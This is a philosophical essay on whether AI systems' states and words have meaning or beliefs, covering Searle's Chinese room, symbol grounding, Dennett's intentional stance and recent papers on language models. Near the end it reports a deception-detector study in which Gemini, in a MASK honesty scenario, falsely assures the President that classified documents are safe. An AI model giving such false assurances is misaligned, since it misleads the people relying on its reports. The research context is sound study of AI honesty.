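The agent's message about Friday gets its meaning from how English speakers use its words. Many philosophers think that whatever happens inside the agent also gets any meaning it has from people. On their view, a computer handles symbols as a post office handles letters, and the symbols mean something only to the people at either end. A chess program's states would then be about bishops only because programmers and players treat them that way. The best-known argument for this view is a thought experiment by John Searle.

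### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, discussed a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story does not mention it. Programs of this kind could give the same answer because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" said that such a program literally understood the story. Searle did not object to "weak AI", which uses programs only as tools for studying the mind.

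Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, identifying each symbol only by its shape. He does not know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands out answers. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English ones.

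In the Chinese case, Searle does what a computer does when it runs the program. He argued that if he can do this without understanding Chinese, then running the program isn't enough to make a computer understand Chinese either. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood French less well than English, and German less well still. But he understood no Chinese at all, and he thought the computer understood none either.

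### The argument in four steps

Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, restated the case as an argument with three premises:

1. Computer programs are formal. Their rules deal with the shapes of symbols and not with what the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have content.
3. Form alone does not constitute content and is not sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

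The first premise is true of a program as a set of instructions, but a running process is more than a set of instructions. A knitting pattern keeps no one warm, but a jumper knitted from it does. Searle replied that the physical features of a particular machine can't support strong AI, which says that only the program matters. He saw no logical reason why his own computers could not give off consciousness as they gave off heat, but if they did, he thought the hardware would be responsible.

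This reply leaves out the causal organisation that, on Chalmers's account of implementation, all machines running a given program share. That organisation is neither an abstract pattern nor specific to one material. Searle therefore also needs to show that this organisation is not enough for content, and the first premise does not include that claim.

Few people reject the second premise. Eliminativists such as Rosenberg do, but they would not credit a program with thoughts either.

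Searle regarded the third premise as a logical truth and defended it by returning to the Chinese room. Suppose he treats the symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking in through the window takes them for predictions about the stock market. The symbols and rules are the same whether the symbols are read as Chinese, chess moves or stock predictions, so their form does not determine which reading is right. The farmer's and the museum's counters support the same conclusion.

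A program's symbols could have meaning of their own even if people can read them in several ways. Someone could also match the activity of Ava's nerve cells to chess moves, and Ava might still be thinking about rain. If a state has a meaning, the fact that it can be read in other ways shows only that something besides its form determines that meaning.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that we can't trust our impression of the Chinese room. As Searle reports their analogy, someone might argue that light can't be electromagnetic because shaking a magnet in a dark room doesn't light it up. But light is electromagnetic, and shaking a magnet does produce waves, at a frequency far too low to see. Searle answered that physicists explained light by the causal powers of these waves, whereas 0s and 1s have no causal powers to discover. This is true of 0s and 1s as abstract symbols,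 but the voltages in a running machine do have causal powers. The Churchlands' analogy gives us good reason to distrust our impression of the Chinese room, but no reason to think there is any understanding in it.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rejects the third premise for any subject in which we can specify what counts as a correct answer. He starts from what the rule book would have to contain. The people outside could ask, in Chinese, for the product of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, and a finite book can't list all the answers, so it must contain a method for working them out. Choi measures the difference with a ratio that he calls intelligence density:

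intelligence density = log *N* / *C*

Here *N* is the number of different outputs the system can produce, not counting those that can be predicted from one another, and *C* is the length of a full description of the system. A table of ready-made replies gets longer with every reply, so its density falls towards zero as it grows. A table covering every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10^400 entries, and its density would be about 10^-400. But a method for multiplying stays the same length however large the numbers are, so its density grows without limit. Choi says a system whose density grows this way *knows* its subject. A rock has a density of about zero, because nearly all its responses can be predicted from one another.

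The point about the rule book is a useful correction, because the term suggests a traveller's phrase book, when Searle would have to carry out an enormous calculation. It is less clear that Choi has refuted the third premise. He takes meaning in a given subject to be the arrangement of operations that produces correct answers, but Searle granted from the start that the answers were as good as a native speaker's. The two counters also add by the same method and get the same score, although their totals are about different things. Choi leaves the origin of intentionality, the issue Searle was raising, for separate work.

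### Could the whole room understand?

Critics often reply that the man in the room is only one part of a system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. They say the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises the rules and does all the calculations in his head, so that he no longer needs the room. The man would still understand no Chinese, and since nothing in the system would be outside him, Searle concluded that the system would not understand Chinese either.

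This does not follow, because part of a thing can do what the whole cannot. An emulator is a program that lets one computer imitate another. The imitated computer may open an old file that the host's own software cannot read, even though the imitated computer is entirely inside the host. Similarly, a process that the man carries out in his head might understand Chinese although he does not.

Searle also considered this version, and objected that the part of the man that speaks English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. But that describes what the man knows about the squiggles, and his critics claimed that something other than the man understood Chinese. His better objection was that they had no independent reason to believe in this second understander. Their only evidence was that the man ran the program and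 gave the right answers, and the dispute was about whether that is enough.

Searle also argued that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too. This argument is less persuasive, because on a strict account of implementation a stomach does not run a program that answers questions in Chinese. So the systems reply exposes a gap in Searle's argument, but it does not show that the system understands anything.

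### Robots, water pipes and piles of stones

Other critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot, with a camera for seeing and limbs for walking and hammering nails. Searle pointed out that they were conceding his main claim by adding causal relations with the world to the program. He also denied that the addition would help. He imagined doing the computer's work inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he handed out would move the robot's legs, but he would know none of this and would go on matching shapes.

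The ignorance of the man inside the robot would matter if a state could be about something only when someone in the system knew what it was about. Theories like Dretske's and Millikan's do not require this, and nobody expects a nerve cell in Ava's head to know what its signals are connected to. If one of these theories is right, the robot's states could be about nails even though the man has never heard of them.

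A third group of critics imagined a program that simulates every firing of the nerve cells in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the computer with water pipes, in which each connection stands for a connection between nerve cells. A man looks up which valves to turn, and Chinese answers come out. Searle found it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. He thought the simulation copied the pattern of firing but not the causal powers by which brains produce thought.

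The apparent absurdity of water pipes understanding Chinese is weak evidence that they cannot. It would seem just as absurd that a kilogram and a half of wet tissue could understand Chinese if we did not know that brains do. Searle treated pipes and brains differently because of his theory of the brain, and the pipe example adds little support to that theory.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, showed how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. In principle, someone could run Schank's program on it and get answers to questions about hamburgers. Searle wrote that stones are "the wrong kind of stuff" to have intentionality. His four-step argument does not establish this. If its premises are true, running the program would not be enough to give the stones thoughts, but running it on brain cells would not be enough to give them thoughts either.

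Searle explicitly limited his argument to the claim that nothing could think *solely* because it ran the right program. He thought that machines can think, because people are machines of a kind. He even said that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that brains think and fit some description of a computer.

The language-model agent does more than run a program. It is connected to a calendar, its emails reach a dentist, and a long history of training produced its settings. The argument does not rule out that these connections and this history give its states content, so anyone who denies that they do needs another argument.

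### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's challenge into a problem for researchers to solve. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) describes the problem as how the symbols in a purely symbolic system could get a meaning that is not "parasitic on external interpretation". Harnad compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. However many words she looks up, she finds only more words.

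Harnad proposed connecting a basic stock of symbols to the world through the senses. A robot might learn to pick out horses and stripes by sight and attach a symbol to each. It could then learn from a description that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. Unlike the robot in Searle's example, which has a camera attached to a finished program, this one would build its other symbols on those tied to things it can recognise.

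But the disjunction problem arises for the robot too, since a cow on a dark night may trigger its symbol for horses. Harnad's proposal therefore needs a theory of content like Fodor's, Dretske's or Millikan's, and it faces the same difficulties as those theories.

### A coin detector in Panama

Searle and his critics mostly agreed that people's thoughts have meaning of their own, but disagreed about whether a machine's states could. Dennett doubts that anything has meaning in Searle's sense. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) begins with a drinks machine built in the United States. A device inside it enters a state he calls Q when someone inserts a quarter. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts the device into Q, and we say that it has made a mistake.

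Now suppose the machine goes to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 match US quarters in weight, thickness, diameter and metal, so the machine accepts them. Nothing inside it has changed, but its job is now to detect quarter-balboas. If a tourist puts in a US quarter and the machine goes into Q, it has made a mistake, although the same response would have been correct in Chicago.

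For Dennett, what the machine's state means when it accepts its first quarter-balboa depends on why the machine is in Panama. If a local drinks company chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, it has detected one correctly. If someone shipped it there by accident, its state means nothing in particular until people start to rely on it. He also imagines that the machine keeps a count of accepted coins, started in the United States and continued in Panama, but the count doesn't settle what the machine is detecting either.

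Searle, Fodor and Dretske could agree with all of this, because they thought that such devices have only derived intentionality. Dennett disagrees with them about people. He imagines a man called Jones, who knows horses well and wakes up on a planet where the fields are full of "schmorses", animals that only an expert could tell from horses. Jones looks at one and has the thought he would express as "That's a horse." Believers in original intentionality say that he must really be thinking either, wrongly, that it is a horse or, rightly, that it is a schmorse, unless the move has confused him so badly that he thinks neither. Dennett says that there may be no further fact that settles which he thinks, as with the coin detector.

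### The sleeper's robot

Dennett's second example is meant to show that people's aims are as borrowed as any machine's. Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century, so he arranges to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for more than four hundred years. A fixed building couldn't be moved if somebody decided to put a motorway through it, so he builds a giant robot to carry the capsule around.

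The robot has to find energy and avoid danger without his help, and it will meet other robots on similar missions. It therefore needs to plan, learn from its mistakes and form alliances. It may spend a century on a project it judges useful for keeping him alive. Another robot may even persuade it to abandon him.

Dennett's opponents say the robot has only derived intentionality, because all its aims come from its maker's wish to stay alive. Dennett replies that human intentionality is then derived too, because natural selection shaped people in much the same way. The biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as "survival machines" for their genes, but people pursue projects that do nothing for their genes, just as the robot may neglect the sleeper.

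The obvious reply is that natural selection has no meaning for people's thoughts to borrow. The robot's states could borrow their meaning from the sleeper's thoughts about the year 2401, but genes have no thoughts, and natural selection consists of some organisms leaving more descendants than others. If people's thoughts came to be about things through natural selection, they did not get their aboutness from anyone's interpretation or use of them, so they have original intentionality in the sense defined earlier.

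Dennett anticipated this reply. He agreed that nothing in natural selection represents anything, but argued that selection can still favour a design for one reason rather than another. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, tries to push the other eggs out of the nest. Cuckoos do this because it removes rivals for food, though the chick doesn't know the reason and nobody planned it.

The example makes it easier to believe that purposes can exist without anyone having them in mind. But this helps Dennett's opponents as much as it helps him. If such purposes can give people's states their content, then that content is not borrowed from an earlier thought. Calling both people's content and the robot's "derived" hides a difference, since the robot's supposedly came from a mind and people's came from a process without one.

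Dennett's robot is still a problem for the view that a designed thing can have only borrowed meaning. After two hundred years, many of its internal states would result from things that happened to it long after the sleeper fell asleep. Dretske, in a letter that Dennett quotes, accepted that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, though not at the moment of its creation. So the fact that people built a system does not show that all its meaning comes from them. Whether the robot's goals would be its own is a separate question.

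### Do a language model's words mean anything?

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words don't have even borrowed meaning, because language models lack the intentions that meaning requires.

Grindrod suggested that the rest of a conversation can settle which word a speaker used, in place of an intention, but there is an example in which it does not. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she is talking about a cricket bat. Most people would judge that what Sita said was false. Her intention settled which word she used, although everything else in the situation suggested the word for a cricket bat.

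This example shows that an intention can override the context, but the context may still settle something when there is no intention. If a language model writes, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it can fly," it seems perverse to say that "bat" might as well refer to sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that we pretend a competent speaker wrote the sentence and choose the reading that is most useful to us. They compare this to reading a sentence in an ant's trail, but Grindrod's point about the history of words applies here too.

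They do not require speakers to think about grammar or conventions. Sita intends to talk about the animal if her concept of that animal leads her to say "bat". They argue that nothing similar happens in a language model. The model first splits text into tokens, which need not be words or even meaningful parts of words. It then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and "bat" gets the same vector whichever meaning the writer had in mind. They doubt that a model can register that its vectors stand for words, because engineers can also train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans.

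The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of the calculation. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, later steps adjust each token's vector according to the tokens around it, so "bat" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. Only experiments can show whether such differences play the same role as Sita's two concepts. The point about proteins seems weaker still, because a nerve cell can't detect whether its signals began in an eye or an ear.

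### Referring through other people

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words can refer to things because of the community the words come from. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version of their main example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. But she has still said something false about Peano, an Italian mathematician, because she picked up his name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen say that a language model picks up words in the same way. It learns from "forms with particular histories of meaningful use", and those histories connect the words to things.

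Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. They cite the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who observed that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very undemanding, since most speakers could not state it. They admit that they see no clear argument either way about whether models can have it.

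The aardvark example does not seem to help Mandelkern and Linzen's critics much. Kripke's use of "Napoleon" stopped referring to the emperor because he gave the name to an aardvark. If nobody reassigns a name, it might keep its usual reference by default. A general connection to English speakers would still not determine whether "bat" in a model's output refers to the animal or the club, so Mandelkern and Linzen also need something like Grindrod's appeal to context.

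Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever raise a more radical objection, that philosophers have built their theories of meaning around human beings. They propose that a system can refer to the main causal source of a body of information it received in training, and that it needs no intention to do so. If most of the information a model associates with "Peano" comes ultimately from Peano, the name refers to him, even if much of it is false.

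Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned to associate with the name, then a bank's chatbot would be talking about the boxer when it told some other Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to treating each *name* as having a single source. But if the model keeps what it has learned about different Muhammads separate, Cappelen and Dever can look for the source of each body of information. Their critics also point out that most effects do not represent their causes. Any causal theory has to deal with this problem, whether it is about machines or people.

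Others compare a language model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing, and perhaps a model passes on meaning too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a model produces new sentences rather than reproducing a text someone wrote, as a copier does. They also imagine a language, English\*, with the same grammar as English but quite different meanings. If texts in English\* had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same settings and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that the model is not sensitive to meaning.

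Mandelkern and Linzen can accept the example but reject the conclusion. On their view, the model trained on English\* texts would be using words of English\*, so its outputs would look the same as ours but mean something different. The example is a problem only for someone who thinks a model's internal workings determine what its words mean.

If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the meaning of a model's words is borrowed, but so is the meaning of "Peano" when Lucy uses it, since people learn most names from other people. The important difference may be that Lucy also has thoughts about her teacher and her breakfast that do not depend on anyone else's words.

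### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière coined the term "vector grounding problem" for the version of Harnad's problem that arises for language models, whose internal states are vectors. Recent writers have not accepted their solution, which relies on the functions a model acquires in further training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye still cite the problem as a reason to think models can't refer to things, because text gives models no information about what words stand for.

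That reason looks too strong. Text carries information about the world in Dretske's sense whenever the writer would have written something else if the facts had been different. A railway timetable carries information about trains even for someone who has never seen a train.

Keshet also holds that the intentionality of language models is only derived. He says a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because people supply the meaning of the reading. He thinks a model trained only on text can relate symbols only to other symbols. Adding pictures and sound helps less than it might seem to, he says, because models that receive them still rely mainly on text and often describe things that are not there.

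The evidence about pictures shows that such models are unreliable, but it doesn't show that their states are about nothing. A fuel gauge that is usually wrong is still about fuel. Keshet can reply that the gauge gets its meaning from people, but his argument then depends on whether training can give a model's states meaning in the way people gave it to the gauge, and the models' errors are irrelevant to that. His paper describes training as predicting the next token and doesn't discuss the kind that rewards an agent for leaving a calendar in the right state.

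Giving an agent a calendar does not settle the disagreement. When the agent checks Thursday, it gets back more text, and Searle wrote that all the computer has "is more symbols". But the text it gets depends on whether there is an appointment on Thursday.

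## Is it enough for having beliefs that belief talk predicts behaviour?

When the user says that the agent knew about the clash on Thursday, she has noticed that it reads the calendar and avoids times that are already booked, and she expects it to do the same next week. She has not examined its training or traced where its words come from. Daniel Dennett thinks that if enough expectations like hers come true, the agent needs nothing more to count as a believer.

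Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, makes the same claim about people. He holds that a believer is any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably, and in great variety, by treating it as rational and attributing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett starts from the behaviour of the whole system, whereas Dretske, Fodor and Millikan start from a single internal state and ask what makes it about something. On his view, a system believes whatever we attribute to it under the most predictive interpretation.

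### A stone, a lighter and a chess program

Someone drops a stone from a tower. Gravity adds 9.8 metres a second to its speed every second, so after half a second it is falling at about 5 metres a second. We can predict this from the stone's situation and the laws of physics alone. Dennett calls predicting things this way the physical stance. In principle it works for everything, but we rarely have enough information or time to use it on anything complicated.

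Most people who own a cigarette lighter could not explain why the flint sparks, but they can predict that turning the wheel will produce a flame. They assume that someone designed the lighter to do this and that it will work as designed. Predicting behaviour this way is called taking the design stance. It is easier and quicker than using physics, but riskier, because the prediction fails if the lighter is wet or empty.

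Someone playing against a chess program usually can't use either method, because she doesn't know the state of its circuits or the details of its code. But she can treat it as a player who wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and so expect it to take a rook she leaves undefended. This is the intentional stance. In Dennett's description, we decide to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do what would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. This rarely picks out a single chess move, but it may leave only half a dozen worth considering.

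His main rule for assigning beliefs is to assume that the system believes every truth that its experience has made available and that is relevant to its interests. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs. If the language-model agent books an appointment on a day when its user is abroad, we might say that it believed she was free because it had correctly read that her calendar was empty.

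### Why isn't a stone a believer too?

We could say that a stone on a hillside wants to stay where it is and believes that it can do so by keeping still. This correctly predicts that the stone will keep still. Dennett raises the same problem about the lectern in his lecture room, which might be a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. He answers that we already knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. Treating a dropped stone as something that wants to reach the ground is no better, because this predicts the direction of its fall, which we already knew, but not its speed.

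In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. A thermostat might believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. McCarthy considered such a description legitimate if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us to understand, predict or repair the machine. It is hardly useful for a thermostat, because we can easily explain how the metal strip works.

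Belief talk can be useful even when we have a program's complete code. McCarthy points out that we often can't observe what state a running program is in, and that simulating it together with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. A programmer may also find a fault by asking which false belief would explain the program's behaviour, and then looking for the code responsible. For example, if an agent books every appointment an hour late, the programmer could start by supposing that it thinks the dentist is in Paris, one time zone away.

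Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, notes that we could describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, and that we tell it what we want by flicking it. This description is coherent and never gives a wrong prediction as long as the switch works. But Shoham says it "does not buy us anything", because we have a simpler mechanical description that predicts the same things.

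This suggests that we should ascribe beliefs to a thing only if doing so predicts more than a simpler description does. The stone and the light switch fail this test, as does the thermostat for anyone who knows how it works. The chess program passes easily.

Shoham adds that we need a precise theory of what we are ascribing and a demonstration that the machine satisfies it. Computer scientists have done this for knowledge in networks of processors. They say that a processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible state of the network in which that processor's own state is the same as it is now. For example, processor A knows that processor B received A's last message if A could not be in its current state otherwise. The definition is unrealistic for people, since it implies that they know everything that follows logically from what they know. But it let researchers prove that their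 systems for exchanging messages worked, using statements that would have been very long without the word "knows".

Applied outside networks, the same definition would imply that a boulder knows about a glacier if only that glacier could have made its scratches. So the definition does not separate processors from stones. Only the usefulness of describing them as knowing things does, and that seems to depend on who is using the description.

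### Would a better physicist find any believers?

An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without saying that it believes anything. A much cleverer engineer might be able to do the same for a chess program, and a being who could calculate the path of every particle might be able to do it for Ava. The American philosopher Robert Nozick put this objection to Dennett, imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. If belief exists only where belief talk is the best available way to predict behaviour, then people are believers for one another but not for the Martians.

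Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of her fingers and vocal cords. She could have placed the same order in countless other ways, for example by using different words or asking a colleague to call, and the market would have reacted in much the same way. Someone who does not see what these ways have in common does not understand what happened, even if they predicted every movement.

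In another of Dennett's examples, a woman answers the telephone and tells her husband to pick up a bottle of wine, since he is bringing his boss to dinner. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle. A Martian without the idea of belief could make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, so the listener's success would look like magic to it.

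Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. This answers the charge that beliefs exist only for certain observers. It doesn't yet explain why a method's predictive success should amount to the existence of the things it mentions. Navigators predict the positions of stars well enough by imagining them fixed to a rotating sphere, even though no such sphere exists.

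### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to supply the missing step. He considers a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. Transmitting the picture by listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), but stating the rule is much shorter. Dennett says that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has found it.

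The pattern can survive errors. Suppose a faulty printer gives some dots the wrong colour at random. We can still state the rule and then specify the exceptions. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, information theory gives the smallest number of bits that the exceptions require on average:

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

| Chance that a dot is wrong | Bits needed for the exceptions |
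|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

Even with a quarter of the dots wrong, the rule and its exceptions take less space than the full list, and the bars are still visible. With half the dots wrong, nothing remains of the pattern. Often we can leave out the exceptions and just say that the picture shows five bars with a quarter of the dots wrong. Dennett thinks describing people by their beliefs is like this. It ignores a huge amount of detail and sometimes gives the wrong prediction, but it is so much shorter than a physical description that we gladly accept the errors.

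Dennett's next example is a chess-playing computer in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game takes place on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and every other square will be off. Some groups of squares move across the grid, and others destroy what they meet. In principle, someone could build a general-purpose computer out of these groups and program it to play chess. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about 10^13 squares, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide at one square per millimetre.

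Such a computer could run a chess program. Anyone could predict its future perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps. Or they could identify which groups of squares stand for which moves, work out White's best move, and predict the result in their heads. The second method might fail, since the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but it takes far less work.

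Searle would object that the squares stand for chess moves only because somebody decided to read them that way. Dennett accepts that we need a scheme for reading them, but with a good scheme we can predict which squares will come on next. We could not do this with Putnam's scheme for reading a program into a stone, because he assigned the labels after the stone had gone through its states.

A stone's behaviour is also easy to compress, since we can describe all of it over an afternoon by saying that the stone didn't move. So a pattern in behaviour isn't enough for belief. The pattern must be one that we describe best by mentioning beliefs and desires, and we can describe the stone's behaviour better without them.

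Dennett also uses patterns to explain how beliefs can cause things. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer passers-by read English. Changing the colour of the letters will affect the crowd less than changing what people can understand from them. So what people come to believe makes a testable difference, even though every step from the sign to their legs is physical. A critic who argues that beliefs cause nothing because the physical steps are enough would have to say the same about the shape of a key, and everyone accepts that its shape is why it opens the door.

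Fodor wanted more than successful prediction. He thought belief talk could succeed only if separate structures in the brain corresponded to beliefs, with other processes adding the errors. Dennett answers that many small processes can produce an orderly result without containing a copy of it, as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without anything in the bird representing those principles. Finding out whether language models contain states that correspond to beliefs requires experiments on the networks themselves.

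### Two good interpretations of one person

Suppose that Brown and Jones both know Ella well and bet on what she will do. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but sometimes bet differently because they disagree about the rest. For example, Brown expects her to order steak and Jones expects lobster. Each wins some of these bets and treats his losses as noise. Over many years both make money, and neither can improve his account of her by studying the bets the other wins.

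Dennett says there may then be no fact about whether Brown or Jones is right. Donald Davidson, who also thought that we find out what people believe by interpreting them, compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the disagreement. People who use different temperature scales still expect the same weather, but Brown and Jones expect different things from Ella, possibly even about whether she will take her own life.

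Many people will feel that Ella must have had one set of beliefs all along, though this feeling is strongest in ordinary cases, where everyone who knows her would agree on what she believes. Dennett thinks that serious rival interpretations of a person are very rare, because people do so many different things that few interpretations can fit them all.

Rival interpretations are much easier to find for simple machines. If we connect a thermostat's control mechanism to a float in a water tank, the state that meant the room was too cold now means the water is too low. Dennett therefore suggests describing the thermostat's belief only as "the A is too F", where A and F could be almost anything. He then imagines giving it an eye that can see people shivering, an ear that can hear their complaints, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It also buys its own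 fuel and checks the windows for draughts. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do without being rebuilt, until in practice only one interpretation fits.

This gives Dennett an answer to the puzzle of the farmer's and the museum's counters. Each is so simple that only its location makes its total about sheep or visitors. The language-model agent is between the counters and Ava. Many interpretations will fit its behaviour if it can only read and edit a calendar, but fewer will fit if it also telephones the dentist, checks the trains and apologises for the delay.

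### A machine that looks up every answer

The American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to pass any behavioural test without thinking. In *The mind as the software of the brain*, Block (1995) imagines an hour's conversation by keyboard. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible inputs is finite. For each possible opening remark, programmers write down a sensible reply of the kind that Block's Aunt Bubbles would give. If the person asks for an explanation of general relativity, for example, the reply might be to ask her nephew, the professor. The programmers do the same for everything the person might type next, and so on until the hour is up. The machine finds the conversation so far in this huge table and prints the stored reply.

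The machine would talk as sensibly as Aunt Bubbles, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a juke-box", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He argues that looking up a stored reply is an unintelligent way to produce one, whoever or whatever does it, and denies that this is prejudice against machines that work differently from people.

Block was arguing against a definition of intelligence, and he treats belief as a separate matter. Still, it is hard to believe that his machine, which is like a juke-box, has opinions about relativity. Yet it seems to satisfy Dennett's definition, because we could predict what it will say by asking what Aunt Bubbles believes and wants, and no simpler description would do as well.

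A defender can point out that nobody could build the table. Even Choi's much smaller one would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Block answers that a definition has to give the right result for possible cases as well as actual ones. This seems correct if Dennett is defining belief. But the size of the table suggests why prediction works as evidence, since any machine small enough to exist would have to compute some of its replies, as someone following Searle's rule book would.

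Another answer is that the table does show signs of belief, but the beliefs are the programmers'. They had to think about Aunt Bubbles to write each reply, much as a novelist thinks about her characters. If so, we can't tell whose beliefs they are from the machine's behaviour alone, and must also know how the replies were produced. Dennett could add a condition about this to his definition, but then successful prediction would be evidence of belief without being enough to constitute it.

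A program can make a good impression without providing the evidence of belief that Dennett asks for. In a 1991 contest at the Boston Computer Museum, five of ten judges took a version of ELIZA for a human being. The program looks for words such as "father" and gives a prepared response. Block, one of the referees, says most of the judges didn't know how to ask it a difficult question. Anyone who expected the program to remember and use what she told it, as a person would, would soon have been disappointed. The judges' mistake therefore counts against using short conversations as a test, but not against using predictions over a long period and a wide range of situations.

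### What does a chatbot want?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's recent paper *What Does ChatGPT Want?* applies these ideas to language models. It starts from interpretationism, the view that a system's beliefs and desires are those that make the best sense of its behaviour. Users who assume that ChatGPT wants to be helpful can predict that it will answer a French question in French and shorten a letter when asked. Assuming that it wants to predict the next word, which was its first task in training, tells them very little about what it will do. On Dennett's principles, the desire to be helpful is therefore the better one to ascribe, however ChatGPT was trained.

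In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to avoid a dispute over whether a system's beliefs are real. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it is raining. Someone who thinks that real belief requires consciousness can accept that language models have quasi-beliefs, and so can someone who thinks the models have real beliefs. Dennett would see no need for the "quasi". The term is convenient for describing what models do, but by design it leaves open whether their states are about anything.

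Cappelen and Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that models such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the full sense, though they leave consciousness aside. They start from observable behaviour, such as ChatGPT answering questions. Answering a question normally requires knowing something, and knowing something requires believing it. They treat the behaviour as evidence of belief, whereas Dennett says that belief consists in behaving in a certain way.

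The argument depends mostly on its first step. If "answers questions" means only that the model produces text that people can use as an answer, then Block's table answers questions too, and we can't infer that it knows anything. If it means more, a sceptic will not accept it as an observation. Cappelen and Dever are right that critics too often dismiss such descriptions as metaphors without argument. But they still need a reason to think the usual connection between answering and knowing holds for a system so unlike the people we learned it from.

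It is also hard in practice to say what a model believes, because its answers depend on the role it has been given. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), working at Google DeepMind, told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then called itself Qwen, and they found it very difficult to make the model stop, although strong evidence that it could not be Qwen sometimes worked. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect disappeared.

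They compared this with stories from an honesty test called MASK. In one, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether classified documents are safe after a breach that nobody else knows about. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice. When the researchers told the model after a MASK story that it could stop playing a role, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini.

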